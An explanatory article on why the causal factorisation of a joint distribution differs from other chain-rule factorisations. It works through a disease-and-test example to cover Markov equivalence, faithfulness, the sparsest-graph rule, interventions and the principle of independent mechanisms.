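# Why the causal factorisation of a joint distribution differs from other chain-rule factorisations

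## Why does every ordering of the variables give a valid factorisation?

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that a set of variables can take. The chain rule of probability writes any joint distribution as a product, called a chain-rule factorisation, with one factor per variable. Each factor gives the probabilities of its variable conditional on the variables before it in a chosen order. Any order can be used. Ten variables have more than three million possible orders, and the product for each one equals the original distribution exactly.

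Usually only a few of those orders run from causes to effects. The causal factorisation is the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. All the factorisations fit the data equally well, so researchers in statistics, economics and machine learning, who treat the causal one as special, need a reason other than fit.

Most work on this question uses diagrams of variables and arrows. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces these diagrams to the path diagrams Sewall Wright drew in 1921. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with developing the modern framework in the 1980s. Psychologists took up the framework around 2000, and economists some years later.

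### A disease and a test

Let D be whether a person has a certain disease (D+ if ill, D− if healthy) and T be the result of a test for it (T+ if positive, T− if negative). Suppose 10% of people are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people.

Among a thousand typical people, then, 100 are ill, of whom 90 test positive and 10 negative. The other 900 are healthy, and 180 of them test positive while 720 test negative. Dividing by a thousand gives the joint distribution, with row and column totals added:

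| | T+ | T− | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D+ (ill) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| D− (healthy) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |

The totals are marginal probabilities, the probabilities of one variable regardless of the other. Adding up the T+ column gives P(T+) = 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. The textbook *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes this kind of summing as forgetting, because the total no longer separates people who were ill from those who were not.

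Conditional probability goes the other way and puts information in. The probability of A given B is

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A, B)}{P(B)},$$

which makes sense only if P(B) is above zero. In the table it amounts to looking at one row or column and rescaling it so that it sums to 1. Among people who test positive, the share who are ill is 0.09 / 0.27, so P(D+ | T+) = 0.333. Among people who test negative it is 0.01 / 0.73, so P(D+ | T−) = 0.014. Two thirds of the positive results come from healthy people, because the healthy are so much more numerous.

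### Two factorisations of one table

Multiplying both sides of the definition by the denominator gives P(A, B) = P(B) P(A | B). Either variable can play the part of B, so the table has two factorisations:

$$P(D, T) = P(D)\,P(T \mid D) = P(T)\,P(D \mid T).$$

The left-hand product starts from the prevalence and then asks how the test behaves in the ill and in the healthy. The right-hand one starts from the overall rate of positive results and then asks how many people with each result are ill. Multiplying out both of them returns the same four numbers:

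| | Disease first | Test first | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.27 × 0.333 | 0.09 |
| Ill, negative | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.73 × 0.014 | 0.01 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.27 × 0.667 | 0.18 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.73 × 0.986 | 0.72 |

(The conditionals in the test-first column are rounded. With the exact fractions, 1/3 and 1/73 for the ill, the agreement is exact too.)

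The disease causes the test result, so the disease-first product is the causal factorisation and the test-first product, P(effect) P(cause | effect), is the reverse factorisation. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on which variable is the cause. Someone who believed that positive results caused the disease could still use the test-first values, 0.27, 0.333 and 0.014, to reconstruct the whole table correctly.

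Nor is the reverse factorisation a curiosity. Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(T) gives Bayes' rule,

$$P(D \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(T)},$$

and a doctor with a positive result in hand wants exactly what it delivers. The laboratory can measure how often the test detects known cases; the patient wants to know the chance of being ill. Even counting the numbers does not favour a side. Four probabilities that sum to 1 leave three free, and each factorisation uses three: 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 with the disease first, 0.27, 0.333 and 0.014 with the test first.

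### The chain rule for any number of variables

With more variables the same step repeats. Take $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in some order and split off the last one, then the last of those that remain, and so on down to the first:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(X_1)\,P(X_2 \mid X_1)\,P(X_3 \mid X_1, X_2) \cdots P(X_n \mid X_1, \dots, X_{n-1}).$$

Every ordering gives a valid factorisation because each conditional is a ratio of joint probabilities. The factor for $X_2$ is $P(X_1, X_2)/P(X_1)$, and the factor for $X_3$ is $P(X_1, X_2, X_3)/P(X_1, X_2)$. In the product, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the full joint probability.

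The cancellation works however the variables are numbered, so Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, lets the user order them arbitrarily before applying the rule. There are n choices for the first variable, n − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings (2 for two variables, 6 for three, 24 for four).

Reversing the order also gives the same joint probability when there are three variables. Suppose a doctor sees only the test result and prescribes a drug to half of the patients who test positive and to nobody who tests negative. In the order disease, test, prescription, the probability that a person is ill, tests positive and gets the drug is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. In the reverse order, the probability of getting a prescription is half the 0.27 probability of testing positive, or 0.135. Everyone with a prescription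 tested positive, and a third of them are ill, so the product is 0.135 × 1 × 1/3 = 0.045.

The backward order includes the probability of illness given a prescription and a negative test, which is undefined. Nobody gets a prescription after a negative test, so calculating it would require dividing by zero. The factorisation is still valid because the earlier factors already multiply to zero, the correct joint probability for that combination, and the product stays zero whatever number replaces the undefined factor.

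Reordering the variables doesn't change how many numbers a chain-rule factorisation needs. If each of the n variables has two values, the joint distribution has $2^n - 1$ free numbers. A chain-rule factorisation needs one number for its first variable, two for the second, four for the third, and so on, for a total of $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$ in any order. It needs fewer only when some variable doesn't depend on all of its predecessors, and people draw graphs to keep track of which predecessors each variable depends on.

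### Parents and the Markov condition

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow into it. Its descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards, and all other variables are its non-descendants.

Conditional independence links a DAG to a distribution. X is independent of Y given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y would not change the probabilities of X. A distribution satisfies the Markov condition relative to a DAG if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

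Take the graph D → T → R for the doctor's patients. The only parent of R is T, and D is a non-descendant of R, so the Markov condition requires that among people with the same test result the ill and the healthy get the drug equally often. They do, since the doctor looks at nothing else. The factor P(R | D, T) therefore shrinks to P(R | T), and the distribution becomes

$$P(D, T, R) = P(D)\,P(T \mid D)\,P(R \mid T),$$

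which takes five numbers instead of seven. If the doctor also examined the patients and prescribed more often to those who looked ill, the condition would fail, and so would this product.

There are three common ways to put the Markov condition. The local form is the one just given. The factorised form requires the joint distribution to equal the product of each variable's distribution given its parents:

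$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(X_j \mid \text{parents of } X_j).$$

The global form covers sets of variables and uses paths, which are routes along the arrows in either direction. A set C blocks a path if the path passes through a variable in C where two arrowheads do not meet. C also blocks a path if two arrowheads meet at a variable on the path and neither that variable nor any of its descendants is in C. The global form requires A and B to be independent given C whenever C blocks every path between them.

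These forms are equivalent. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, state the result for distributions that have a density of a standard kind, which includes every finite table of probabilities. The equivalence holds even if the table contains zeros, as the University of Oxford's lecture notes *Directed Graphical Models* point out, so it covers the doctor who never prescribes after a negative test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition*, Hitchcock (2010) gives a short argument for half of the equivalence, by listing the variables so that parents come before their children, applying the chain rule, and using the local form to remove from each factor every predecessor that is not a parent.

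### Why a complete graph fits every distribution

A complete graph is a DAG with an arrow between every pair of variables. Here there is nothing to strike out.

At least one variable has no parents, because otherwise a walk backwards from parent to parent would eventually return to a variable it had already visited, and the graph would contain a loop. Because the graph is complete, this variable has an arrow to every other variable. Placing it first in the order and removing it from the graph leaves a smaller complete graph, to which the same argument applies. Repeating this step puts all the variables in one definite order, in which each variable's parents are all the variables before it and its descendants are all the variables after it.

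Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent, given its parents, of any non-descendants that are not its parents. In a complete graph, no variable has such non-descendants, so every distribution satisfies the condition. The factorised form shows this more directly, because when each variable's parents are all its predecessors, the product over parents is the chain rule, which always holds. Statisticians call such a model saturated. *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (2021) states the general result that every distribution over a set of variables is Markov relative to the complete graph on them.

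Each ordering of n variables corresponds to exactly one complete DAG, so there are n! complete DAGs, and any distribution satisfies the Markov condition relative to all of them. This is true even when the variables are independent. In *Pearls of Causality #2*, the blogger rpatrik96 treats the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in and the number of people who drowned after falling into a pool as independent. Their distribution is still compatible with an arrow in either direction, because an arrow permits a dependence without requiring one, and only missing arrows constrain the distribution.

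D → T and T → D are the two complete graphs on the disease and the test. No data from the joint distribution could show that either graph violates the Markov condition.

### Two readings of one graph

People can mean two different things when they draw an arrow. Separating them explains how D → T and T → D can both give valid factorisations without being equally good accounts of a medical test.

A DAG can be read as a list of conditional independences or as a causal claim, in which an arrow marks a direct effect of one variable on another. D → T and T → D both imply no conditional independences, so they are equivalent on the first reading, but they contradict each other on the second. Wang and colleagues show the same contrast with a complete graph on three variables: a background characteristic, a treatment and an outcome. The graph restricts nothing as a statistical model, but as a causal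 model it determines what would happen under an intervention, an outside change to how the treatment comes about. The product formula belongs to the independence reading. Ambuehl and colleagues note that it contains the probabilistic information in a causal DAG but none of the causal information.

The statistician Philip Dawid has long warned against assuming that a DAG that represents independences also represents causes. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) argues that the arrows in such a DAG have no meaning of their own. They are like the construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. Reading the DAG causally requires "a fresh start, with new semantics". Dawid thinks that much of causal discovery, the attempt to learn causal graphs from observational data, skips this step.

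Pearl accepts that a DAG that lists independences is valid along any ordering, causal or not. But he adds that people rarely draw one against the direction of time and causation, and he shows why with five variables: the season, rain, a sprinkler, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. Someone who builds the graph in the order slipperiness, season, sprinkler, rain, wetness must decide at each step which earlier variables matter, and those judgements are very hard to make. This difficulty is good evidence about how people store what they know, but it doesn't show that the distribution favours the causal ordering, because a person with the full table of probabilities could compute every one of those judgements in any order.

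An assumption called the causal Markov condition connects the readings. Janzing and Schölkopf postulate that if a DAG is the true causal structure, then the distribution satisfies the Markov condition relative to it. They support this with a model in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and all the noise terms are independent of each other. Every distribution that arises from such a model satisfies the condition. The converse does not hold, because the distribution also satisfies the Markov condition relative to many false graphs, as the complete graphs show.

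The postulate also requires the variables to include every common cause of any two of them. An unobserved common cause of two observed variables is called a confounder. Suppose that old age made people more likely to have the disease and, separately, more likely to test positive, but nobody had recorded age. D → T would still fit the table, as it fits any table. But the gap between 90% and 20% would then mix the effect of the disease on the test with the effect of age on both, so P(T | D) would no longer describe the effect of the disease alone on the result. The examples that follow have no confounders unless one is named.

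## How much of the causal order do conditional independences reveal?

A missing arrow implies a conditional independence, which data can contradict. The two graphs of the disease and the test have no missing arrows, so data can't contradict either. With three variables, one order may allow a missing arrow where another doesn't, and that difference can be evidence about causes.

Suppose two fair coins, A and B, control a lamp, C. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The lamp comes on (C = 1) with probability 0.9 if at least one coin shows 1, and with probability 0.1 if neither does. In the order A, B, C, the factor for A takes one number. So does the factor for B, because B is independent of A. The factor for C takes four, one for each combination of the coins, which makes six in all. (Three of those four happen to be 0.9, but a graph records only which variables matter.)

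The order C, A, B needs seven numbers, with one for C, two for A given C, and four for B given both. B needs four because the coins are dependent given the lamp's state. When the lamp is on and A shows 0, B probably lit it, so B shows 1 with probability 0.9. If A shows 1 instead, that already explains the light, and the probability that B shows 1 returns to 0.5. Of the six possible orders, only the two that put the lamp last, A, B, C and B, A, C, need just six numbers.

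### Graphs that imply the same independences

Such a saving doesn't always point to the causal order. The chain A → C → B, its reversal B → C → A and the fork A ← C → B take five numbers each, and all three imply that A and B are independent given C. The doctor's patients form a chain of this kind, from disease (D) to test (T) to prescription (R), and three different sets of five numbers describe them:

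| Graph | First variable | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → T → R | P(D+) = 0.1 | P(T+ given D+, D−) = 0.9, 0.2 | P(R+ given T+, T−) = 0.5, 0 |
| R → T → D | P(R+) = 0.135 | P(T+ given R+, R−) = 1, 0.156 | P(D+ given T+, T−) = 0.333, 0.014 |
| D ← T → R | P(T+) = 0.27 | P(D+ given T+, T−) = 0.333, 0.014 | P(R+ given T+, T−) = 0.5, 0 |

The second row gives the factorisation for a causal order in which prescriptions cause positive tests and positive tests cause the disease. Its factors multiply to the correct joint distribution, apart from rounding.

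Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. D → T ← R is not equivalent to the graphs in the table, because it implies that the ill and the healthy get the drug equally often, whereas 45% of the ill and 10% of the healthy get it. So the data exclude this arrangement of the arrows and leave the other three.

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two DAGs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow runs between them in either direction. A collider is a variable at which two arrowheads meet, and it is unshielded if the variables at the other ends of those arrows are not adjacent.

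This follows from the blocking rule of the global Markov condition. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. Geiger and Pearl prove in *On the Logic of Causal Models* that this rule finds every conditional independence that follows from a graph, so we can compare the independences two graphs imply by comparing their d-separations. Nothing d-separates adjacent variables, because no third variable can block the arrow between them. If two variables are not adjacent, the set of all their parents d-separates them. The d-separations therefore determine which variables are adjacent. They also determine the unshielded colliders. If A and B are not adjacent but both are adjacent to C, any set that d-separates A from B excludes C if C is a collider between them and includes C otherwise. Verma and Pearl complete the proof by showing that if two graphs have the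 same adjacencies and unshielded colliders, every open path in one has a counterpart in the other.

Sometimes the test also fixes arrows that don't meet at a collider. In Geiger and Pearl's example, rain and a broken pipe can each make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement can make someone slip. Rain and the broken pipe are independent until someone learns that the pavement is wet, so the arrows from both must point to the wet pavement. The third arrow must then point from the wet pavement to slipping, so no other graph is equivalent to this one. The reverse arrow would form a new unshielded collider with the arrow from rain, which would imply that rain and slipping are independent.

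How often independences are this informative depends on which graphs tend to occur in nature. Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, find that with ten variables an equivalence class contains 3.7 graphs on average. For a graph drawn uniformly at random, *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) proves that the expected size of its class stays bounded however many variables there are. But such graphs are dense and have many colliders. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) shows that the expected size grows exponentially with the number of variables for sparse random graphs, in which the expected number of neighbours per variable stays below some constant. One reason is that a large sparse graph has many pairs of variables that are adjacent only to each other. Reversing the arrow in any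 such pair gives an equivalent graph, so each pair doubles the size of the class.

### Choosing among the graphs that fit

Markov equivalence groups graphs into classes, but inferring which class contains the causal graph requires an assumption beyond the Markov condition. That condition alone doesn't exclude the complete graphs, which satisfy it for every distribution, including that of the coins and the lamp.

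The weakest assumption in common use is minimality, which says that removing any arrow from the true graph would break the Markov condition. Minimality rules out unnecessary arrows, such as an arrow from A to B in the complete graph for the order A, B, C, but it doesn't determine the order. Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, take any order of the variables and draw an arrow from one variable to a later one only if the two remain dependent given everything else that precedes the later one. When every combination of values has positive probability, the resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition and is minimal, so every order yields a minimal graph. For the coins and the lamp, two orders give A → C ← B, and the other four give complete graphs, which are also minimal.

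Raskutti and Uhler propose choosing the orders whose graphs have the fewest arrows. For the lamp, this sparsest-graph rule picks A → C ← B, which has two arrows, while the other orders give graphs with three. They prove that the rule finds the true equivalence class exactly when every graph outside that class either has more arrows than the true graph or violates the Markov condition.

A small change to the lamp produces a tie. Let it come on with probability 0.9 if the coins differ and 0.1 if they agree. Then any two of the three variables are independent, although each depends on the other two together, and the joint distribution is completely symmetric. A → C ← B, A → B ← C and B → A ← C all satisfy the Markov condition with two arrows, and they aren't equivalent. *Causal Razors* (2023) accordingly separates two assumptions: that the true graph is among the sparsest, which holds here,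 and that only its own equivalence class is, which doesn't. (If both coins were biased, the tie would disappear.)

Faithfulness is the stronger assumption that a distribution contains no conditional independences except those the graph implies, which is the converse of the Markov condition. In the original lamp example the coins are independent, and a complete graph doesn't imply that they are, so faithfulness rules out all the complete graphs. Faithfulness implies the sparsest-graph assumption, which implies minimality. According to *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019), requiring the fewest arrows excludes exactly the same graphs as faithfulness whenever faithfulness holds.

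The sparsest-graph rule is therefore worth its trouble only when faithfulness fails. Raskutti and Uhler describe a case with four variables. These equations, in which the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1, are an instance of it:

$$X_2 = X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 = 2X_2 + N_3, \qquad X_4 = X_1 + X_3 + N_4,$$

where $X_1$ is also normal with variance 1. $X_1$ causes $X_2$ directly, yet the two are independent given $X_4$. A method that relies on faithfulness and tests this independence would delete the arrow between them. But every graph outside the true class needs at least five arrows and the true graph has four, so the sparsest-graph rule still gets the answer right.

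Trying every order takes a lot of computation, since eight variables have 40,320 orders and twenty have more than two quintillion. In Raskutti and Uhler's simulations, which go up to eight variables, their method recovers the true adjacencies more often than the competing methods they tried. *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (2026) describes later versions that move through the orders by small local changes instead of trying them all.

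Park and Raskutti show in *Identifiability assumptions for directed graphical models with feedback* that once graphs may contain loops, preferring the fewest arrows is no longer always a milder assumption than faithfulness. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) raises the same possibility for cases where some variables are unobserved.

### When two paths cancel

In other cases the sparsest graph is wrong too. Let X, $N_Z$ and $N_Y$ be independent and normal with variance 1, and let

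$$Z = 2X + N_Z, \qquad Y = 3Z - 6X + N_Y.$$

X affects Y along two paths. One extra unit of X adds 2 × 3 = 6 to Y through Z and subtracts 6 through the direct arrow. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3$N_Z$ + $N_Y$, which doesn't contain X, so X and Y are independent.

The true graph is complete, with arrows X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. But the distribution also satisfies the Markov condition relative to X → Z ← Y, which has only two arrows. The sparsest-graph rule picks this second graph, which leaves out one true arrow and reverses another. It even comes with a linear model that reproduces the joint distribution exactly:

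$$Z = 2X + 0.3Y + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 0.1 and is independent of X and Y. Someone who believed this model would expect that raising Y by one unit would raise Z by 0.3, and that forcing Z up would leave Y alone. In reality changing Y does nothing to Z, and raising Z by one unit raises Y by 3.

Careful analysis of this joint distribution could not have caught the error, because the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, note that faithfulness is untestable for someone who knows nothing about the graph. In their realistic example of cancellation, opening a window lets in cold air, and a thermostat turns up the heating just enough to compensate. The window then seems to have no effect on the room's temperature, although it affects it by two routes.

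Like cancellation, an exact copy of a variable can create an independence that the graph doesn't imply. Boeken and colleagues also describe a case where D is a common cause of A and C, and B is an exact copy of D. Anyone who knows B knows D, so A and C are independent given B, even though B lies on no path between them.

### Why cancellations might be rare

The usual defence of faithfulness is that cancellations need a coincidence. In the linear example, the coefficient on X → Y has to equal minus the product of the other two. The triples of coefficients that satisfy this equation form a surface with zero volume in the three-dimensional space of possible triples.

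In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, Meek (1995) proves the corresponding result for probability tables. For a given graph, any independence that the graph doesn't imply holds only where a certain polynomial in the conditional probabilities equals zero, and the solutions have zero volume. There are only finitely many such independences, so all the unfaithful choices of conditional probabilities together also have zero volume, or measure zero. If the conditional probabilities came from any smooth distribution, the chance of an unfaithful result would be zero.

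Boeken and colleagues extend the idea to distributions that no finite list of numbers can describe, for which volume has no standard meaning. They show that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful.

This is also why the missing arrow in the lamp example counts as evidence about causes. If the lamp came first and affected both coins, and A affected B, the lamp would be on with probability 0.7, and six other probabilities would need just the right values to make the coins independent. If those six stayed the same but the lamp were on half the time, B would show 1 with probability 0.5 when A shows 1, and with probability 0.34 when A shows 0. In the true order, the coins would stay independent whatever values the lamp's four probabilities took.

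But the argument assumes something about where the numbers came from. A mechanism is the process that sets a variable from its direct causes, and the conditional distribution of the variable given those causes represents it. Janzing and Schölkopf make the assumption explicit when they say that unfaithful distributions almost surely don't occur if "nature chooses" the conditionals for different variables independently, according to some density. They also relate this to a principle about the length of descriptions. Strictly, a smooth distribution over all the numbers would allow some dependence between mechanisms. It would not allow one mechanism to be an exact function of the others, which is what an engineer arranges when designing a thermostat. The defence of faithfulness therefore already relies on the idea that mechanisms are separate from each other.

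Near-cancellations are a more practical worry, and Meek thinks the interesting questions about learning from samples concern them. If the coefficient were −5.9 instead of −6, the cancellation would no longer be exact and faithfulness would hold, but the correlation between X and Y would be only about 0.03. A researcher would need nearly 8,000 observations for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With a few hundred, the researcher would usually fail to detect the dependence and would again choose the wrong graph.

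One remedy is to assume strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the graph permits to have some minimum strength. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, show that this assumption lets us bound the risk of error at a given sample size, however small the minimum. But strong faithfulness fails on a set of parameter values with positive volume, so its failures can't be dismissed as having measure zero. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) measures that volume and finds in simulations that it grows considerably as the graph gains more rings of adjacent variables, since a ring connects two variables by more than one path, and effects along different paths can cancel.

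### When no arrow is missing

If the coefficient were −5, the two paths would no longer come close to cancelling. With enough data, a researcher would correctly find no independences among X, Z and Y. All six complete graphs would then fit, and each would be minimal, faithful and as sparse as possible, so the researcher could not infer the direction of any arrow from this result.

The same happens whenever the true graph is complete, and the equivalence class then contains n! graphs for n variables. In the smallest case, with two variables, the dependence between the disease and the test rules out a graph without an arrow between them, but no independence test can distinguish D → T from T → D. Janzing and Schölkopf name Markov equivalence as one of the basic limitations of these methods and a reason to look for other rules of inference.

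Confounders weaken the conclusions further. If one unobserved variable affects the observed variables A and C, and another affects B and C, then A and B are independent but become dependent given C, just as in A → C ← B. Verma and Pearl represent an unknown common cause with a two-headed link. When such causes are possible, an unshielded collider still shows, assuming faithfulness, that C causes neither A nor B, but no longer that A and B cause C.

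### Dawid's objection

Dawid objects that causal discovery reads causes into a diagram of independences, and his objection goes beyond how many graphs represent the same independences. He argues that the example of the chain, its reversal and the fork, which all represent the same independence, is already enough to show that nobody should take the direction of an arrow at face value.

Dawid thinks it also doesn't help to say that arrows stand for direct causes. Checking whether such a graph is right requires an understanding of "direct cause" that doesn't come from the graph, and Dawid finds almost no work that provides one. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), Dawid argues for keeping formal causal language separate from intuitive causal assumptions.

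Dawid's own proposal defines causes by interventions. It adds a node to the graph to record whether a variable arose naturally or someone set it, and to what value. One variable causes another if setting the first to different values changes the distribution of the second. The three graphs for the doctor's patients therefore predict different effects of forging the test results. Under D → T → R, forging them would change the prescriptions but not the illnesses. Under R → T → D, it would change the illnesses but not the prescriptions, and under D ← T → R, it would change both. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, regards Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with ordinary causal graphs.

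Defenders of causal discovery can accept much of this and reply that they don't infer causes from independences alone. They also assume that the true causal graph satisfies the Markov condition and that the distribution is faithful to it. If those assumptions hold and there are no confounders, the independence of the coins implies that the lamp doesn't cause them. The assumptions may be false, and people in the field have said so from early on. Verma and Pearl point out that one can always choose a causal model's parameters so that spurious independences appear and a graph that isn't equivalent to the model's own also fits.

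This reply answers the charge that researchers move unthinkingly from one reading of a graph to the other, but not Dawid's further question of why anyone should think the assumptions appropriate. For faithfulness, the best available answer is that nothing has tuned the mechanisms to one another. A table of probabilities for the coins and the lamp can't establish that, because someone could have produced the same table by tuning the numbers in a factorisation with the order C, A, B.

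## What does the causal factorisation say that the others do not?

All the factorisations of the disease-and-test table give the same answers about the thousand people in it, but they give different answers when somebody interferes. Suppose a corrupt laboratory prints "positive" on every report. Nobody falls ill because of this, so 10% of people still have the disease. To get that answer from a factorisation, we need a rule for how the interference changes the factors, and the usual rule gives the right answer only for the causal factorisation.

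### Deleting a factor

The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that fixes the variable X at the value x. The rule is to delete the factor for X and keep all the others:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i)$$

for combinations of values in which X = x, and zero for all other combinations. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, call this the truncated factorisation, and they find it already implicit in a formula that James Robins published in 1986. Deleting the factor amounts to replacing it with one that gives x a probability of 1. The same idea covers milder changes, in which new probabilities replace the old ones in a single factor.

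Forging positive reports is the intervention do(T+). In the causal factorisation, this deletes P(T | D) and leaves P(D), so P(D+ | do(T+)) = 0.1, which is correct. If the reverse factorisation is read causally, as the claim that T → D, the intervention deletes P(T) and leaves P(D | T+), so forging the reports would wrongly be predicted to raise the share of ill people from 0.1 to 0.333. The same reading also gives the wrong result for do(D+). If someone infected the whole population, 90% would test positive, but under T → D the rate of positive results would stay at 27%.

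The figure 0.333 is correct, and a doctor reading an honest report needs it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with umbrellas. Seeing people with open umbrellas suggests that it is raining, but closing the umbrellas doesn't stop the rain.

In the causal direction, seeing and doing happen to agree here, since P(T+ | do(D+)) and P(T+ | D+) are both 0.9. A confounder would break the agreement. Suppose half the population is old, but the old make up 80 of the 100 ill people. The test detects the disease in 95% of the ill who are old and in 70% of the ill who are young, while healthy people test positive 20% of the time at any age. The table for D and T is the same as before, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9. With A for age, the causal factorisation is P(A) P(D | A) P(T | A, D), and infecting everyone deletes the middle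 factor:

$$P(T{+} \mid do(D{+})) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(T{+} \mid a, D{+}) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.825.$$

Conditioning on the disease weights the two detection rates by the age distribution of people who are ill, P(a | D+). Intervening on the disease weights them by the age distribution of the whole population, P(a). Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) explain in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that the weights change because the intervention breaks the link between age and disease.

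A researcher who had no record of age and applied the rule to D → T would wrongly predict 0.9, so the rule's accuracy depends on the graph. But Bareinboim and colleagues point out that knowing the parents of the variable acted on is enough, because deleting a factor is the same as dividing the joint distribution by that factor wherever it isn't zero.

### Where the rule comes from

The truncated factorisation is not a theorem of probability. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a pair of assumptions. One is that the distribution after any intervention still satisfies the Markov condition relative to the graph. The other is modularity, which says that the distribution of a variable given its parents stays the same under any intervention on other variables:

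$$P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i,\ do(S = s)) = P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i),$$

where S is any set of variables that doesn't include $V_i$ and the values of the parents are consistent with s.

The truncated factorisation follows from the Markov condition and modularity. The Markov condition lets us write the distribution after the intervention as a product with one factor for each variable given its parents. The factor for the variable we fixed equals 1, since that variable is certain to have its assigned value. Modularity lets us replace each remaining factor with its value from before the intervention.

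In Pearl's example of the season, rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement, a running sprinkler is normally evidence of a dry season. If a gardener turns it on regardless of the season, the factor for the sprinkler given the season disappears, and the sprinkler's running is no longer evidence about the season. The pavement still responds to water as it did before. That last claim is modularity, and a controlled experiment could establish it, but no amount of data collected without intervening on the sprinkler could.

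### Three changes to the disease and the test

Forging every report is a crude intervention. In an epidemic, prevalence might rise to 50% while the test works as before. Or the laboratory might buy a better kit that cuts false positives from 20% to 5% while the disease spreads no faster or slower. The table gives both factorisations after each change:

| Situation | P(D+) | P(T+ given D+, D−) | P(T+) | P(D+ given T+, T−) |
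|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.333, 0.014 |
| Every report forged | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.1, undefined |
| Prevalence of 50% | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.818, 0.111 |
| False positives at 5% | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.667, 0.012 |

Each change affects only one factor in the two causal columns, on the left, but both factors in the two reverse columns. The epidemic, for example, changes one of the three numbers in the causal factorisation and all three in the reverse one. A doctor who had memorised that a third of positive patients are ill would be badly wrong during the epidemic, when more than four fifths of them are.

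The reverse factorisation still fits each new table exactly. Someone who believed T → D could therefore describe the epidemic, but only as several changes that happen to fit together. If p is the prevalence, then

$$P(T{+}) = 0.2 + 0.7p, \quad P(D{+} \mid T{+}) = \frac{0.9p}{0.2 + 0.7p}, \quad P(D{+} \mid T{-}) = \frac{0.1p}{0.8 - 0.7p}.$$

As p varies, the three numbers in the reverse factorisation follow a single curve. If T caused D, we would have to explain why two supposedly separate mechanisms always change together along that curve. If D causes T, a rise in the number of people who caught the disease is enough to explain the changes.

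But which factors stay fixed depends on what changed. Suppose a researcher builds a study from equal numbers of positive and negative test records. P(T+) becomes 0.5, and the reverse conditionals keep their values of 0.333 and 0.014. The causal factors now change. Prevalence in the study is 0.17, and the test is positive for 96% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. The researcher has only selected which records to include, so no mechanism has changed. A factor that stays fixed is therefore a sign of causation only if a mechanism changed, and comparing the probabilities before and after doesn't by itself show whether one did.

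### The principle of independent mechanisms

Bernhard Schölkopf, Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and others have turned such cases into a general principle. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) writes that the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". These modules are the mechanisms that the factors of the causal factorisation represent.

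The two verbs give the principle two senses. In the influence sense, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. In the information sense, knowing some of the mechanisms gives us no information about another. With only two variables, the principle is that the distribution of the cause and the distribution of the effect given the cause are independent in both senses.

Mechanisms can be independent even when the variables are strongly dependent. For example, a disease and its test result are closely related, but the frequency of the disease and the accuracy of the test do not depend on each other.

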